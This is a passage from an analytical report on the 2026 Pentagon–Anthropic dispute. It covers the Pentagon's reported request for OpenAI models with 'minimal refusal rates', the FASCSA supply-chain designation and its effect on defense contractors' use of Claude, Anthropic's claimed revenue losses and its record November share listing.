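The Pentagon tried to reduce the models' ability to refuse. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon says none of its active contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase.

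There are reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI had also signed a paper on 6 February agreeing to a version with the same number. The classified agreement of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

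Whichever account is right, the document shows that the Pentagon was worried about refusals by any model, not only Claude. This supports the D.C. Circuit's view that a model's training can matter as much as the contract for its use. But if OpenAI is telling the truth, the document also shows that a company could reject a term the Pentagon wanted without becoming a security risk.

### What the migration did to the first aim

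Hegseth's first aim was for Anthropic to accept the use of Claude for all lawful purposes. The migration to other models did not achieve this, and Anthropic never signed such an agreement. Each system that moved also made an agreement less urgent for the Pentagon and left it with less to offer Anthropic in return.

Hegseth did better on the policy behind that aim. In his January memorandum, he had called for "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, and OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted some version of it. He got several leading AI models on those terms, but not Anthropic's, the models he said he wanted in his February post.

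OpenAI's contract also makes the Pentagon's original dispute with Anthropic look narrower, because the Pentagon accepted a written limit on domestic surveillance, even one that covered purchased data. The two sides disagreed more seriously about weapons, where Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if the law and Pentagon policy did not require one. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer all AI companies the same terms and to resolve its dispute with Anthropic.

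### Michael's answer in November

Michael gave another version of the dispute on CNBC on 20 November. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), a website that reposted an account of the interview, he said Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans would be much broader than the two restrictions. He may have been thinking of earlier drafts, since senior officials told the Times that Anthropic at first presented 25 pages of limits. But by February only the two restrictions were left, and Anthropic did not object when the military used Claude in the war with Iran.

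The interviewer also asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Michael said it was not using Claude for "war activities", for supply chain work or for anything Anthropic refuses to allow, Freedom Bunker reported. In October his department's spokesperson had said, without qualification, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael's answer did not rule out the NSA's separate use of Mythos, or perhaps some office or research work with Claude, but he did not say any such work was happening.

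## The effect on Anthropic's business

Emil Michael gave that interview the day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The company had just raised $81.3 billion in one of the largest share sales in history, less than nine months after Hegseth told military contractors to stop dealing with it. That ban was his third aim, and it failed in the form he announced. Anthropic did lose some business because of the narrower ban that survived in court, though probably not much for a company of its size.

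### What contractors may still do with Claude

Read literally, Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" would have stopped an Army boot supplier from buying Claude for its marketing staff, and stopped Amazon from renting servers to Anthropic. The surviving FASCSA designation covers much less.

FASCSA gives the defense secretary two powers, described in a brief to the D.C. Circuit (Wolff, Das and colleagues, 2026, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*). He can ban a product from all his department's purchases, but only after consulting a federal council on supply chain security and weighing factors set by law. Or he can exclude a supplier from a particular purchase or class of purchases under section 4713, as Hegseth did.

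The restrictions reach contractors through two clauses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rules. FAR 52.204-29 goes into requests for bids, and FAR 52.204-30 goes into contracts. The second clause applies to whatever a company uses "as part of the performance" of the contract. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a contractor may have to find out where it directly or indirectly uses Anthropic's products in government work and report this to the government. It may also have to stop using them if the Pentagon tells it to.

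A company that develops radar software for the Pentagon might use Claude to write some of the code and to check payroll timesheets. Hegseth's post would have ended both uses. Under the FAR clauses, writing the code is part of performing the contract, so the company may have to report that use and replace Claude. It can probably keep using Claude for payroll, because it would have to pay its staff with or without the radar contract. MeriTalk reported after the April stay ruling that defense contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

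Payroll is not always separate from contract work. If the Pentagon pays a contractor by the hour and Claude sorts the billed hours, the government could argue that this is contract work too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects administrative uses to need case-by-case assessment. A cautious company might drop Claude everywhere because one AI supplier is easier to manage than two with a legal boundary between them, so Anthropic can lose more business under a narrow ban than the law requires.

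The trade associations said their members had spent weeks trying to work out what the government's social media posts and changing statements required. Some members had already built Claude's work into their products and did not know whether they had to redo it. The associations were supporting Anthropic in court, but the Air Force's later trouble finding Claude inside suppliers' software suggests the problem was real.

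### Who left and who stayed

Many defense companies acted before the legal details were settled. Reuters' *Defense contractors, like Lockheed, seen removing Anthropic's AI after Trump ban* (2026) quoted lawyers on 3 March who expected contractors to drop Claude even though the ban might fail in court. These companies compete for parts of a budget of about $1 trillion a year, and few would risk losing that business over a choice of AI model.

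Lockheed Martin, the largest American defense contractor, said it would "follow the President's and the Department of War's direction" and look for other language models, Fortune reported. Alexander Harstrick, managing partner of J2 Ventures, an investment firm that backs defense startups, said that ten of its companies had backed off using Claude for defense work and were replacing it. Most of them had large defense contracts and so interpreted the requirements very strictly, he said, according to Capital Brief.

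But lawyers for Microsoft, also a large military supplier, studied the designation and decided that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense.

The largest technology suppliers went much further. At least five of the eight companies the Pentagon chose in May for its classified networks made large deals with Anthropic in 2026. In April, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. In deals made or revised between May and October, it agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon were among the buyers in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares alongside the November listing.

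The order in Hegseth's post would have forbidden all of this, but Judge Lin had blocked it by April, so these companies were not breaking the law. Still, the Pentagon was relying on them to replace Claude while they were helping to build and finance Anthropic. SpaceX, for example, supplied the Pentagon with Grok and Anthropic with the computing power to run Claude. The Pentagon could not easily have enforced Hegseth's ban without losing several of its suppliers.

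### The losses Anthropic claimed

Anthropic put figures on the damage when it sued in March. All of them are the company's own estimates. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, calculated how much revenue was at risk under different readings of the ban, in a declaration that The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduced:

- If customers stopped using Claude only in their work for the Pentagon, hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue would be at risk.
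- If defense contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon feared any dealings with Anthropic, revenue from them could fall by 50 to 100 percent.
- Across the whole business, after allowing for how likely each customer was to take the broadest reading, the loss in 2026 could be "multiple billions of dollars".

Rao also said a major investor had told him the Pentagon was contacting the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. If so, the department was following up on the post directly rather than leaving contractors to interpret it themselves.

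Two other executives described losses in more detail, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector, expected Anthropic to immediately lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said Anthropic had lost more than $100 million in expected sales when the partner switched models for its Food and Drug Administration work. The dispute had also disrupted talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions, and one customer had paused a $15 million contract. A financial technology company had cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, citing the "situation" with the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

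Smith's examples are better evidence than Rao's figure of billions because they describe decisions that customers had already made. They do not establish a final loss, however, since a disrupted negotiation may still end in a sale. Anthropic also had a reason to present the damage as large, because it wanted a judge to find that it was suffering irreparable harm. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report from after the listing, says Anthropic claims that the exclusion has cost it billions in missed business, but notes that this is the company's assessment and not a sum set by a court.

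Amodei was more reassuring in public, writing on 5 March that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of customers. This is consistent with Rao's estimate, because Amodei was describing what the letter legally required, while most of Rao's estimate came from customers who might do more than that out of fear. Amodei was partly trying to calm those customers.

### Growth and the November listing

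Early in March, there was reason to think the dispute might seriously damage Anthropic. Fortune (2026) wrote that the designation could have "devastating consequences" for Anthropic's investors, who had recently put in $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. When Anthropic announced that investment in February, it reported run-rate revenue (a yearly figure projected from recent sales) of $14 billion. By 5 March the figure was almost $20 billion, according to Manson and Eastland.

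The growth then sped up. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic's securities filings, summarized in Sacra's *Anthropic*, show revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. By the end of October, its run-rate revenue was $81 billion. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 in September, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*.

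The filings also show a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but this had almost nothing to do with the Pentagon. About $72 billion was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. The main danger was therefore that private customers would leave. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* also quotes the prospectus's warning that the company "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the designation. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the prospectus says the dispute could harm Anthropic's reputation however the lawsuits end, and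 that customers might delay or cancel purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these do not show that the losses had happened.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. On 18 November, the company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range first proposed. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reported that $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion total went to Anthropic. The sale raised more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, though SpaceX's total later reached $85.7 billion with an option to sell extra shares, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*.

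Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* put the company's closing value at about $1.75 trillion, while Adevărul put it at about $1.27 trillion. The figures differ mostly because they count different shares. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion without stock options and restricted stock, and about $1.5 trillion with them. Either way, its value had roughly tripled or quadrupled since Hegseth's post.

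### Michael's remarks and Bannon's complaint

CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether he still thought Anthropic was a supply chain risk. "They're definitely supply chain risks to the Department of War," he said, according to Freedom Bunker, and pointed out that a federal appeals court had agreed. He argued that the department's supply chain is full of weapons developers, so a model they cannot use to develop weapons puts that supply chain at risk.

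Michael's argument only supports keeping Claude out of defense work, even if he described Anthropic's terms correctly, which is doubtful. It doesn't justify stopping a missile manufacturer from using Claude for payroll.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, complained about the timing. Anthropic's shares had fallen to about $87 before the market opened that Friday, and at one point were less than 50 cents above the offer price. Bannon said the stock was "in a free fall" and that the administration needed to "tighten up" its messaging. "Maybe not the day to be on CNBC," he added. In the remarks Freedom Bunker quotes, he did not dispute that Anthropic was a risk.

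Michael probably did not cause much of the fall. The shares had already dropped from a high of $115.10 to $97.17 on Thursday, before he spoke, and investors knew about the designation from the prospectus.

### Why growth does not show that the designation did no harm

Anthropic's total revenue doesn't show how much the designation cost the company, because growth would have looked extraordinary with or without the loss. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the designation had cost it $3 billion in that time, it would otherwise have taken in about $36 billion.

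Most of this growth also came after Lin blocked Hegseth's wider ban, so it does not show that Anthropic could have thrived if every military contractor, including Amazon and Google, had been forced to stop doing business with it.

The dispute may even have won Anthropic some customers. Its main app went to the top of Apple's download charts in early March as people rallied to support the company. These new subscribers could hide the loss of defense contractors in the company's totals.

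Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The designation was in force throughout both quarters, so it doesn't explain the slowdown either. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests other causes, including users' dislike of several Claude models, problems with how Fable retains data, a strong new model from OpenAI and possibly a seasonal dip.

A better test would compare defense contractors with similar companies that do no military work. For example, it could use two groups of engineering firms whose spending on Claude was growing at the same rate before 27 February. If the civilian firms then tripled their spending while the contractors doubled theirs, the contractors would be spending a third less than expected. It would also help to know whether the contractors bought more from OpenAI or Google, since they might have cut back on AI altogether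 instead of switching.

This comparison would miss customers like the financial technology company, which cut its contract because of the dispute even though the clauses apply only to government work. If civilian firms in the comparison group also became nervous about Anthropic, the test would understate the harm. The best evidence for civilian firms would be whether the financial institutions on Smith's March list of deals eventually signed, and whether the customer on that list that had halved its contract went back to $10 million.
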